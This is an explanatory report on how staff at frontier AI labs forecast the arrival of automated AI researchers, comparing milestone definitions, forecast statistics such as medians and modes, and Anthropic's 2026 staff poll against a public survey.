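# Disagreement and forecast revisions among frontier-lab staff on automated AI researchers

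## Who counts as a lab insider and how their forecasts are stated

Companies that train the most capable AI models already use those models to help build the next ones. Many people at these companies expect AI systems to do more and more of the work of AI researchers, who design training methods, run experiments and decide what to try next. They disagree about when AI will do all or nearly all of this work. The date matters outside the companies too, because AI systems that can do AI research could shorten the time between generations of models, leaving everyone less time to prepare.

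The debate centres on OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, referred to here as the frontier labs. An insider is anyone who works or has worked at one of them. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) uses the same list of labs. The 25 researchers interviewed for it in August and September 2025 included seven current and four former employees of these labs.

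Insiders who use the same company's models give dates that are years apart. One lab scientist told Field and colleagues that a model that is really good at coding needs only a little more work to become superhuman at machine-learning research. Another expected only gradual change. Staff within a single company also disagree. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) report that more than half of Anthropic's staff think AI could take over four fifths or more of their current work by 2030, while the rest, who have the same tools, expect less.

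The evidence is also hard to interpret, even with inside access. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, spent 11 weeks in 2026 studying how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic, with access to private data and staff. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the private evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both METR's and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure what to make of it. METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk. It differed from the company in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which called it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

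*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem at a workshop that Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025 with people from the labs, government, academia and civil society. When people who expect slow progress point out that models struggle to operate a mouse and keyboard, those who expect fast progress answer that the software tooling is at fault and that better tools will fix it. When the fast camp lists tasks that AI has taken over, the slow camp replies that those were the easiest to specify and check. Each side can explain the other's evidence without changing its view, so people can look at the same model and keep their own forecast dates.

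### What different insiders see and what they stand to gain

Executives see the most and control what others see. Anthropic had the right to redact METR's report and redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and might have shown other developers how to go faster.

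Executives also have the most obvious reason to favor a near date, because they need to attract investors. A startup founder told Field and colleagues that labs need to raise another $20 billion every year, and Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public. But even with that sale ahead, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for the industry to slow down. It is hard to say whether this hurt him with investors, since they could also take a warning that the technology is moving too fast as a sign that it works.

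Capabilities researchers, who work to make models stronger, often use new models before their release. In autumn 2026 this gave them a considerable head start. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training three models between July and October that it had not released, and unreleased models were behind the speed-up that METR described. Outsiders who leave out such models get a lower estimate of Anthropic's recent pace. Counting the newest internal ones raises it from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times the company's earlier rate, according to the blogger Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

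These researchers are also self-selected. Lab participants told Field and colleagues that "deep believers" often leave academia for the labs. Staff who hold shares also gain when investors expect a lot from AI. A former lab scientist in the same interviews thought the believers had formed their views honestly, because people inside the labs remember what the models were like two and four years earlier and which objections from that time turned out to be false.

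Safety researchers study how models fail or do harm and how people can keep control of them. They generally work with the same models as their colleagues, and may know a model's dangerous abilities better than the people who trained it. They also have an interest in forecasting that automated AI researchers will arrive soon, though not mainly a financial one, because an early date makes their work more urgent and strengthens the case for a slower pace, which some of them want. They overlap with the other groups. McCandlish, for example, defended the redactions and also leads much of Anthropic's safety work.

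Lab staff also include people without technical jobs. Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* puts technical employees at 56% of Anthropic's workforce, down from 61% a year earlier, as sales, finance and recruitment grew faster. NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery* reports that the staff poll Sacher and colleagues used covered 1,334 people in August 2026. If respondents mirrored the company, nearly 600 of them did not have technical jobs. Such employees do see up close what the models can do. One sales representative built a dashboard and a sales pipeline with AI in three to four hours. But that experience is weak evidence about when research will be automated, and a headline about what "Anthropic staff" believe combines these employees' views with those of people who train models.

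Former lab staff can speak more freely than current staff, but their knowledge goes out of date. Daniel Kokotajlo worked at OpenAI from 2022 until mid-2024 and was limited in how far he could speculate publicly while there, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. The AI Futures Project says he quit because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work. Some former staff therefore have a grievance against their old employer, and some have new organisations to fund. Most of the current lab researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed saw a clear path to automated research, while the four former ones had mixed views, though four people are too few to show much.

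METR's researchers don't belong to any of these groups. They never worked for Anthropic, but they saw private data that many of its employees probably haven't seen.

### The authors of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, describes AI taking over AI research during 2027. Field and colleagues name it among the concrete forecasts that have gained traction with AI researchers. Its introduction lists trend extrapolation, wargames, expert feedback, earlier forecasting successes and "experience at OpenAI" as sources, though Kokotajlo is the only one of the group with that experience.

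The team biographies from the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit he founded, list no frontier-lab jobs for his four co-authors. Thomas Larsen founded the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, and did safety research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Eli Lifland worked on Elicit, an AI research assistant, and ranks second on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Romeo Dean studied computer science at Harvard and held a fellowship at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, volunteered part-time on the writing and publicity and disclaims credit for the forecast itself. Brendan Halstead, who later became a lead author of the group's forecasting model, also lists no frontier-lab job.

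Kokotajlo, the only insider among the five authors, did governance research on scenario planning at OpenAI and was not on the teams that train models. He did have colleagues on those teams, and he could see things that the other four authors could not. People without lab jobs can also have a financial interest in a lab. Jonas Vollmer, whom Alexander introduces as a member of the project at its launch, is a venture capitalist whose firm invested early in Anthropic.

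### Median, mode and condition

Someone who says that AI will do the work of AI researchers "in 2027" can mean several things. A full forecast is a probability distribution, which spreads 100% of the forecaster's belief over all possible dates, including "never". Most public statements give only one year, and two years taken from the same distribution can differ considerably. Suppose that at the end of 2026 a forecaster holds the following views about when an automated AI researcher, an AI system that does the work of a human one, will arrive. The numbers are invented.

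| Arrival | Chance in this period | Chance by the end of it |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 22% | 22% |
| 2028 | 17% | 39% |
| 2029 | 13% | 52% |
| 2030 | 10% | 62% |
| 2031 | 8% | 70% |
| 2032–2035 | 15% (under 4% a year) | 85% |
| After 2035, or never | 15% | 100% |

The modal year, or mode, is the single most likely year, which here is 2027. The median date is the point by which the event is as likely as not to have happened. Here it falls late in 2029, because the running total in the last column passes 50% during that year. Both dates come from the same forecast, in which 2027 is more likely than any other year but has only a 22% chance.

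Forecasts of this sort usually have a long tail on the late side, since the event cannot happen in the past but could take decades. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Alexander estimates the gap between AI that can handle 90% of knowledge jobs and AI that plainly outdoes the greatest human minds in nine fields out of ten. He gives a 25% chance that the gap lasts less than a year, 50% that it lasts less than four years, and 75% that it lasts less than ten, a spread that the four-year median alone would not show.

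The year in *AI 2027* was likewise a mode, Kokotajlo's. His median at publication was 2028, and other members of the team had medians later in the 2020s or in the early 2030s. When the group published new dates some months later, several newspapers compared the old mode with newer figures that were not modes, as AI Futures Project complains in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The group had moved its dates later, but this kind of comparison exaggerates the change. With the invented numbers above, it would show a delay of more than two years for a forecaster who had not changed their mind.

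The group also distinguishes its computer model's forecasts from its members' own, which take other considerations into account. In January 2026, Lifland's median date for the automation of software engineering was about a year and a half later than the model's.

Many forecast dates depend on a condition that headlines tend to omit. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (November 2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a Superhuman AI Researcher would likely arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". They define this milestone as roughly the point at which a company would rather keep only its automated researchers than have the best human ones without AI.

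Leaving out a forecast's condition can shift its median by years. Suppose the table above assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development, and the forecaster sees a 30% chance of a slowdown that would push the event past 2035. Accounting for that chance multiplies every probability through 2035 by 0.7. The chance by the end of 2029 falls from 52% to about 36%, and the median moves from 2029 to 2032, while the mode stays at 2027. Two colleagues who give medians of 2029 and 2032 may therefore agree completely about the technology and differ only in whether they allow for a deliberate slowdown.

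Medians can also make a small disagreement look like a large one. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi gives the same milestone a bit less than a 50% chance of arriving in 2027, while Lifland and colleagues give it somewhat more than 50%. Two people at 48% and 52% hardly disagree, but the first has a median in 2028 and the second in 2027.

Some surveys ask how much of the work AI will be able to do by a fixed date, rather than when it will be able to do all of it. IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查*, a Chinese news item based on Business Insider's reporting, says the median answer among Anthropic's staff was that AI will be able to do 95% of the work of developing a new model by the end of 2030. This doesn't tell us when those employees expect AI to be able to do the last 5%, which might be the hard part.

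### Time horizon and recursive self-improvement

Many forecasters extrapolate METR's time horizon. METR gives a model a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long each would take a skilled person. It then fits a curve of the model's chance of success against that human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the model a 50% chance of success. The 80% time horizon comes from the same curve and is always much shorter, as Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* explains. Because these lengths are in human time, a model with a ten-hour horizon may finish a ten-hour task in far less time.

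To turn this into a date, a forecaster chooses how long a horizon the milestone requires and how fast horizons double. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo cut the 80% horizon he thought necessary for automating software engineering from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, had impressed him. The cut amounts to a little over one and a half doublings. At a constant four months per doubling, the pace he was then assuming, this change brings the date about six months nearer. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam doubts the measure itself. He argues that test tasks with clear right answers leave out the mess of real work, and that data from inside OpenAI and Google show that the tasks AI can handle there are much shorter.

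Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building better AI systems, which then do the same. Strictly, the term applies only when no human takes part, but people also use it for the stage that labs have already reached, in which models help people build the next models. Dates are hard to forecast because if a better model shortens the wait for the next one, progress speeds up by itself, and a forecaster who extends today's trend in a straight line will predict dates that are too late.

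The loop can also stall. Toner and colleagues describe a version in which each round of research yields too little to drive the next, so capabilities level off even as AI takes over more of the work. In another version, some tasks are hard to automate and limit overall progress. If AI did three quarters of a project instantly but the remaining quarter took as long as before, the project would go at most four times as fast. They also describe a version in which progress is very rapid but people remain central, because each advance turns up new kinds of work that AI cannot yet do.

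## What counts as an automated AI researcher

People who forecast automated AI researchers often have very different systems in mind. The labs already have AI that meets the easiest definitions, while the hardest require AI that outdoes the best scientists alive. Some people who talk about their "timelines" mean an event rather than a kind of AI system. Zvi lists events they may have in mind, such as the point after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. Two forecasters who seem to disagree may therefore be forecasting different things.

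### Where the definitions come from

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, predicted AI that does research at the level of an intern by September 2026 and more advanced research by March 2028, according to The Information. The chief executive, Sam Altman, described the 2028 system as a fully automated "legitimate AI researcher". Harvey (2025), in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*, explains this as AI that can handle entire research projects autonomously.

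A year later the target date was still 2028, but the standard looked lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a researcher that works "under human supervision". Fortune (2026) reports that it could also set its own research questions, whereas people direct the intern's work. A system could choose its own questions while people still checked its results, and a lab could build that system well before one that needs no checking. Success in 2028 would therefore be a smaller achievement under the 2026 wording than under Altman's.

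Anthropic uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, to measure how far automation has gone. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) breaks AI research into more than sixty tasks in six phases: deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. It rates how much of each task AI does, from 0 (nothing) to 5 (all of it, with little or no human involvement). At level 3, AI does large parts of a task while a person makes the decisions and puts the pieces together. At level 4, AI does most of the task from a general instruction, and a person supervises, corrects and approves.

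Claude, Anthropic's AI model, "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* "Led" means that Claude worked at level 4. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5, where AI would find a problem, decide what to do, and build, test and deploy a solution by itself. In *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, Campbell (2026) sensibly kept the quotation marks around "leads", since a person still approves everything at level 4.

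Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the figure as one of three measures that would let the public follow what happens inside the labs. Anthropic calculated it from internal records such as Slack messages, using its own models to do the rating. Epoch AI calls the scale "quite subjective". EconoTimes' *Anthropic's Index Does Not Test Whether AI Will Beat Researchers* (2026) points out that the index describes who does the work and how closely people oversee it, but doesn't test whether Claude is as good at research as the people it works with. Better rating wouldn't remove this limit.

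Interviewers have used much looser definitions. Field and colleagues say that "AI systems for AI R&D automation", or ASARA, need only contribute meaningfully to the development of frontier models. They took the acronym from the researcher Eth, whose definition requires AI that can replace any remote research worker at the leading companies. They loosened that definition so that participants could describe the future they expected without the interviewer steering them. This was reasonable for open-ended interviews, but it makes the answers hard to combine. Participants' descriptions ranged from a coding assistant that makes a researcher five times as fast to AI that carries out whole research cycles.

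The labs' safety policies also contain definitions, which determine when a company must add safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has two thresholds for AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if, compared with 2024, it helps every researcher as much as a capable mid-career research engineer would. It reaches "Critical" if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it lets OpenAI produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, sustained for several months. The 2025 versions of Anthropic's policy had a lower threshold for AI that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher and a higher one for a dramatic acceleration of progress. Anthropic rewrote the policy in 2026. Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 includes a threshold for AI that can replace any of Google's AI research teams at a similar cost.

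The AI Futures Project's milestones begin with Automated Coder (AC), which its *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes as the full automation of coding. Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), and superintelligence follow. Earlier in 2026, TED-AI had to be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but in November, Lifland and colleagues wrote that it had to be better than them. They also described it as AI that can automate all white-collar work, which is a different threshold because AI could do that without outperforming the top expert in every field.

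The table lists the milestones roughly from easiest to hardest. Neighbouring rows could swap places, because some milestones cover a narrow set of tasks completely and others cover a broad set partly.

| Milestone | Wording | Who uses it | How anyone would know |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI R&D automation, broadly | "any use of AI that accelerates progress in AI R&D" | Toner and colleagues | AI saves researchers time, which it already does |
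| ASARA, loose | "able to meaningfully contribute to the development of frontier AI models" | Field and colleagues | Someone judges what is "meaningful" |
| Level 3, "collaborates" | "AI doing large chunks under close human direction" | Epoch AI; Anthropic | Ratings of work records |
| Automated research intern | "carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction" | OpenAI | The company's own measurements |
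| Level 4, "leads" | "completing most of the task end to end from a high-level ask" | Epoch AI; Anthropic | Ratings of work records |
| "High" self-improvement | Like a "highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant" for every researcher | OpenAI's safety policy, 2025 | The company compares its researchers' work with 2024 |
| Lower AI research threshold | Fully automates an "entry-level, remote-only Researcher" | Anthropic's safety policy, 2025 | The company's tests and staff judgement |
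| Automated Coder (AC) | "would rather fire its human software engineers than forego AI usage for coding" | AI Futures Project | A hypothetical choice, so only indirect evidence |
| Automated AI researcher | "work under human supervision to further progress on deep learning and alignment" | OpenAI | The announcement gives no test |
| Level 5, "autonomous" | "end to end with little or no human involvement" | Epoch AI; Anthropic | Ratings of work records |
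| ASARA, strict | "substitute for any remote R&D workers" at leading AI companies | Eth | AI takes over any remote job without loss |
| Team automation | Replaces "any team of researchers at Google focused on improving AI" | Google DeepMind's safety policy, 2025 | Comparison with real teams at similar cost |
| "Critical" self-improvement | Superhuman research scientist, or a model generation in a fifth of the 2024 time | OpenAI's safety policy, 2025 | Time between model generations |
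| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | "rather fire all their human researchers and rely solely on automated AI researchers" than have the world's best without AI | Lifland and colleagues | A hypothetical choice, so only indirect evidence |
| TED-AI | "better than top human experts at virtually all tasks" | Lifland and colleagues | Comparison with top experts in many fields |
| Superintelligence | "much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks" | AI Futures Project | A wide margin over the best people in most fields |

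### Tasks, people and tests

Some definitions cover only part of the job. AC, for example, is about coding, so a lab could reach it and still need people to choose what to try. Much of the disagreement is about that choice, which depends on what researchers call taste, a sense for which ideas will work. Zvi notes that many people see taste as the main limit on automation, because for now humans have better ideas.

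OpenAI sorted its AI agents' output into Epoch AI's six phases and found that every kind of work grew between January and August 2026, but that high-level planning remained a minimal part. That small share is weak evidence about who makes the decisions, because OpenAI measured output in tokens, the chunks of text that models produce. A decision to drop an experiment takes one sentence, while the experiment's code may take thousands of lines. OpenAI also states directly that people still set its research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to train larger models, which is more useful evidence.

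Definitions also differ in whom they compare AI with. Anthropic's 2025 threshold uses an entry-level researcher, OpenAI's "High" threshold uses a mid-career engineer, and SAR uses the best researchers in the world. OpenAI's term "intern" is confusing because it suggests a beginner, but the definition includes tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

Which human sets the bar matters less if AI moves quickly from the level of typical researchers to that of the best. Lifland and colleagues adjusted one version of the AI Futures Project's model to match METR's findings. In that version, AI typically had the research taste of a median researcher in September 2026, and the median date for SAR was February 2027, so raising the bar from a typical researcher's taste to SAR added only about five months. Someone who thinks the best researchers are far better than typical ones would expect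 that step to take years.

The definitions also use different tests, each of which can mislead. A share of tasks depends on how the work is divided, and a high share can still leave out the hardest part, as with the 95% in the survey of Anthropic's staff. The work also changes as AI takes over parts of it. A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, called the fraction of work done by AI a relatively useless measure because a company with AI does different work. OpenAI says of its own figures that as automation advances, the tasks hardest to automate take up more of researchers' effort. Epoch AI says some human tasks may disappear, since AI systems may not need to write each other memos.

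Asking whether a company would prefer an AI workforce or a human one avoids the problem of counting tasks, because the company would weigh everything at once, including cost, speed and numbers. This differs from asking whether AI is as good as a person, since a lab that can run thousands of copies of an AI researcher might prefer them to the best human team even if each copy has slightly worse ideas.

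Speed of progress is closest to what most people worry about, but it is hard to connect with anything staff notice in their own work. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes Anthropic's estimate that doubling overall progress would take about ten times the productivity gain the company had observed. Redwood takes this to mean that each person would have to work about 40 times faster. It thinks about 5 times would be enough, and puts the figure in the AI Futures Project's model at around 8. Two people could therefore agree that staff work four times as fast and still disagree about whether a lab is close to doubling its progress, since it would be most of the way there on Redwood's estimate and far from it on Anthropic's.

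Forecasters sometimes use one test to predict when AI will pass another. Lifland and colleagues extend the trend in Anthropic's automation levels, which puts SAR in late 2027. The trend is worth extending because it is steep and comes from inside a lab. But the levels measure how much supervision AI gets, whereas SAR depends on whether a company would prefer AI to the best humans. The calculation also extrapolates beyond the data, since Anthropic found no work at level 5 in August.

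### One forecaster, three dates

Suppose a forecaster divides AI research into coding, which takes 50% of researchers' time, running experiments, which takes 30%, and choosing what to try, which takes 20%. She expects AI to take over coding in 2028 and experiments in 2030. She expects it to choose what to try as well as a typical researcher in 2031, and better than the best researcher in 2034. She thinks that no number of AI copies can make up for poor choices. Her dates, which are invented for this example, are medians that already allow for AI speeding up its own development.

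| Question she hears | What AI must be able to do | Her answer |
|---|---|---|
| When would a lab rather lose its software engineers than its AI coding tools? (AC) | Coding | 2028 |
| When will AI be able to do 80% of today's research work? | Coding and running experiments (50% + 30%) | 2030 |
| When would a lab rather keep only its AI researchers than have the best humans without AI? (SAR) | Everything, with better choices than the best researchers make | 2034 |

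Her beliefs are the same throughout, but a reporter could truthfully write that she expects AI to automate AI research in 2028, 2030 or 2034, depending on which question she was answering.

Small changes in the question can also change the answer. If someone asks her about 95% of the work instead of 80%, AI must also do most of the choosing, and her answer moves from 2030 to 2031. The survey of Anthropic's staff used a question of this kind, not one about SAR.

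### Comparing two insiders

In late summer 2026, Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher there, seemed to disagree by about nine months. OpenAI was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028, the date Pachocki had given, while Kokotajlo's August forecast gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) before 2029.

But these dates are for different milestones. OpenAI's researcher works under supervision and doesn't have to outdo the best humans, so it should arrive before SAR. It has to do more than write code, so it probably arrives after AC. In the spring, Kokotajlo's median for AC was mid-2028, and the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts only slightly earlier in August. His date for the system OpenAI describes would therefore fall between mid-2028 and the end of that year, three to nine months after Pachocki's. At the midpoint,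 the gap would be about six months instead of nine.

The gap between Pachocki's and Kokotajlo's dates was small to begin with, and most of it is probably still there. Part of the remaining gap may have nothing to do with AI, because Pachocki's date is a company goal with no stated probability, while Kokotajlo's is a median.

Comparing forecasts under the same definition can also widen the gap between them. In November, Kokotajlo forecast that SAR would likely arrive in 2027, which is earlier than OpenAI's date for an easier milestone. He would presumably give an even earlier date for the system OpenAI describes, so the two are further apart than "2027" and "March 2028" suggest.

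Other forecasts give too little detail for this kind of comparison. In October 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said that an unnamed contact at Anthropic expected AI to beat human researchers at AI research within nine months, or by about mid-2027. According to EconoTimes, Patel didn't explain what "beating" meant, and the contact gave no details of the system or the evidence. If the contact meant SAR, the forecast is close to the July or September 2027 date from one of Lifland and colleagues' simpler calculations. If the contact meant only that AI would do assigned tasks better than a typical researcher, the claim is much weaker and not far beyond what OpenAI says its research intern can already do.

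### Whether anyone could observe an Automated Coder

AC depends on what a company would do if it had to choose between its engineers and its AI tools, and no company is likely to face that choice. A lab whose AI did all the coding might keep its engineers to check the results, or to stop competitors from hiring them. A lab might also lay off engineers to save money long before AI could replace them, so neither layoffs nor their absence is good evidence of whether AC has been reached.

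After the AI Futures Project's spring 2026 update, a reader asked how the group would know that a lab had reached AC, and whether AC would count as reached if AI made development 10 or 100 times faster but one stubborn gap still kept the engineers in their jobs. Under the published wording it could, because a company might well choose a hundredfold speed-up over its engineers. That would be odd, since the group also describes AC as the full automation of coding.

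The authors estimate the date indirectly. Their original model used METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) AC would require. In the discussion of the spring update, one of them said that studies of how much AI speeds up coding would be better evidence than time horizons if they produced a solid trend, and that revenue might also work, for instance if AI coding tools looked likely to earn more than all software engineers combined.

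This is a fair defence of the definition, since economists routinely study choices that people never face, and a hypothetical choice can have a clear answer. It is a weaker defence of the dates, because the indirect evidence doesn't yet reach the milestone. Kokotajlo's forecast assumes that AC needs a time horizon of about a year at an 80% success rate. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, could work for at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR could measure without new tasks. A working year is about 2,000 hours, more than a hundred times as long. The one-year requirement is also partly Kokotajlo's judgement, as he had recently cut it from three years.

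A more direct approach is to ask the people who would have to make the choice. Another commenter on Redwood Research's blog suggested that outside forecasters write the survey they would like lab leaders to give their engineers and researchers. A lab could ask its engineering managers the AC question every few months, with the same wording each time. Managers might exaggerate or misjudge, but outsiders could at least see when the answers started to change.

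## What surveys and interviews show about views inside the labs

No frontier lab is known to have published its managers' answers to such a question, and the public evidence on what lab staff expect is less direct. The main sources are Anthropic's staff poll, mostly about what AI will be able to do by 2030, and interviews that Field and colleagues held a year earlier with 25 people, eleven of whom worked or had worked at a frontier lab. The poll covers only one company and gives few reasons for the staff's answers. The interviews explain participants' reasoning but include too few people for the numbers to mean much.

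### How Anthropic polled its staff

Sacher and colleagues wanted to know why people disagree so much about AI's effect on the economy, and whether they disagree about how quickly AI will improve or how quickly businesses will use it. The study wasn't designed to forecast the automation of AI research. They asked Anthropic's staff and the American public mostly the same questions, choosing the staff because they build and use the most capable models every day. Two of the five authors are university economists, Charles Jones of Stanford and Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia, and Korinek also advises Anthropic on economics.

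The two polls differed in ways that affect the results, according to PyTorchKR's *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a summary on a Korean developer forum. Anthropic ran the staff poll internally from 9 to 12 August and included every department, but did not weight the answers, so departments with higher response rates are overrepresented. The polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 US adults from 11 to 23 August and weighted their answers to match the population by age, sex, education, income and other characteristics.

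Members of the public could answer "don't know", and between 12% and 21% did so, depending on the question. Sacher and colleagues left these people out of the percentages for that question, so their finding that 39% of the public expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 covers only those who gave an opinion. The figure would be 31% to 34% of everyone asked. Staff had no "don't know" option, so an employee with no idea had to guess or skip the question. Some evidently skipped, because only 1,093 of the 1,334 responses could be used in a later calculation that needed answers to several questions.

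The result also depends on who replied. In the poll, 91% of respondents expected a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. As a hypothetical, if only half the company answered and half of the non-respondents agreed, the company-wide share would be about 70%, still a large majority. Non-response therefore probably doesn't reverse the result, but the company-wide share could be about 20 points lower than the poll's figure.

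### What staff expect by 2030

In one question, respondents estimated when AI would be able to do each of eight tasks, from writing routine emails to making a Nobel-level discovery, as well as a skilled professional, whether or not any employer would use it that way. In others, they estimated a share, such as how much of their own working time AI could cover by 2030. The figures below come from Sacher and colleagues and from an Italian news report on their work, TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030*.

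| Question | Anthropic staff | US public |
|---|---|---|
| AI can already design, run and publish a scientific study | About a quarter | About a quarter |
| It will be able to do so by 2027 | About nine in ten | 38% |
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 91% | 39% |
| Average share of own working hours that AI could cover by 2030 | 75% | 28% (people with jobs) |
| AI will be able to do at least 80% of own work by 2030 | Over half | 5% (people with jobs) |

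The staff disagreed a lot. Their average answer was 75%, but more than half of them answered 80% or higher, so the others must have answered much lower. If half the staff averaged 90%, for example, the other half averaged 60%. Someone who answers 60% expects to still be doing a large part of the same job in 2030, while someone who answers 95% expects almost none of it to need them.

The question was about the work people do now. Employees who lose their current tasks to AI may expect to take on new ones, so the 75% figure is not a forecast that Anthropic will need only a quarter of its staff. NDTV reports that 95% of staff expected the company's headcount to grow within a year. These are personal views, and Sacher and colleagues stress that they are not company plans.

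The question closest to the automation of AI research is about developing a new model. IT之家 reported its median answer as 95% by the end of 2030. If that share refers to working time, and people still need as long as before for the remaining 5%, the work could go at most 20 times as fast.

Staff seem to expect AI to take over more of model development than of their own jobs. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the 95% for model development is a median and the 75% for their own jobs is an average, which a minority of very low answers can pull down. Still, a real difference would not be surprising, since model development involves a lot of coding, which AI does well, while a recruiter or a sales manager spends much of the day dealing with people. Respondents may also underestimate how hard model development is, because many of them don't do it and it is easier to see what is hard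 about one's own job than about somebody else's. Separate answers from the staff who train models would show which explanation is right, and would also be the most useful to a forecaster.

The question about scientific studies is more informative about dates. In August 2026, about a quarter of the staff thought AI could already design, run and publish a study as a qualified professional would, and about nine in ten thought it would be able to by the end of 2027. The median date therefore falls between the poll and the end of 2027.

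The question was about science in general and a single study, so this isn't a forecast of an automated AI researcher. A system that could produce a sound study but was poor at deciding which studies are worth doing would fall far short of SAR.

The staff may also have read the question loosely. In the same month, Anthropic rated none of its AI research at level 5. That is compatible with a quarter of them thinking AI could already carry out a study, because the poll was about what AI can do and the ratings are about what it does in practice. But some of that quarter may have pictured a person supplying the idea and checking the result. If the people who said 2027 pictured the same thing, they were forecasting something closer to OpenAI's research intern than to a researcher who works alone.

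### Why staff and public differ about the future

Anthropic's staff and the public gave similar answers about what AI can do today, especially on the more complex tasks, but disagreed about what it will ever be able to do. Depending on the task, 19% to 40% of the public thought AI would never be able to do it, compared with at most 2% of staff on any task.

TecnoAndroid argues that privileged access to models can't explain the gap, because it would also have affected how staff judge the present. This is partly right, since the answers count against the idea that staff know of some striking ability the public hasn't seen. But early access also shows staff how much each new model improves on the last, and forecasts depend heavily on that rate of improvement. Equal percentages also don't imply equal knowledge, because staff who think AI can already run a study may have seen it attempt one, while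 members of the public who think so may be relying on headlines.

Sacher and colleagues attribute the gap to different experience of AI, and some of their results support this. Among Americans who regularly use AI at work, 56% thought it would be able to do at least seven of the eight tasks by 2030, compared with 28% of those who had never used it. Among Anthropic's staff, 96% thought so. But people who already expect a lot from AI are more likely to use it, so high expectations may partly explain use.

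American workers as a whole expected AI to be able to do 28% of their own work by 2030. Those in computing, engineering and science expected 33%, and the regular AI users among them expected 40%. Technical work and regular AI use therefore account for roughly 12 points of the 47-point gap between American workers and Anthropic's staff, or about a quarter of it.

The other 35 points could have several causes. IT之家 mentions that Anthropic's staff have larger budgets for AI tools and often try models before release. They also chose to work at an AI company, alongside others who made the same choice. TecnoAndroid also points to Anthropic's conflict of interest. A single poll can't separate these causes. Anthropic could poll new recruits in their first week and again a year later to see how much of their optimism they brought with them.

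Staff and the public seem to reason in the same way from what they expect of AI. In both groups, people who thought AI would take over more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. Most Anthropic staff expected US unemployment above 12% in 2030, while most American workers expected about 8% or less. The rate was 4.2% when IT之家 reported the results. Since staff also predict mass unemployment, their high expectations of AI aren't simply cheerfulness or promotion, but they may still be reasoning sensibly from too optimistic a view of the technology.

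Headlines about the economic growth that staff "expect" need careful reading, because respondents didn't give the growth figures themselves. Sacher and colleagues fed each person's answers into Anthropic's own economic model, which produced median US growth in 2030 of 17.1% for staff and 5.4% for the public, compared with 2.2% in the previous year. The largest source of the difference was beliefs about how much time AI saves on a task, which staff base partly on their own current productivity.

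Only one round of the staff poll has been published, so it can't show whether staff have changed their minds. Morning Consult repeated the public survey with 7,613 adults in late September, and the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 rose from 39% to 44%. The growth implied by the public's answers barely moved, from 5.4% to 5.6%. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's chief economist and a co-author, says the company is about a year and a half ahead of the wider economy in using AI. If he is right, and if experience explains most of the gap between the two groups' answers, the public's answers should move much closer to the staff's by 2028.

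### Interviews with 25 researchers

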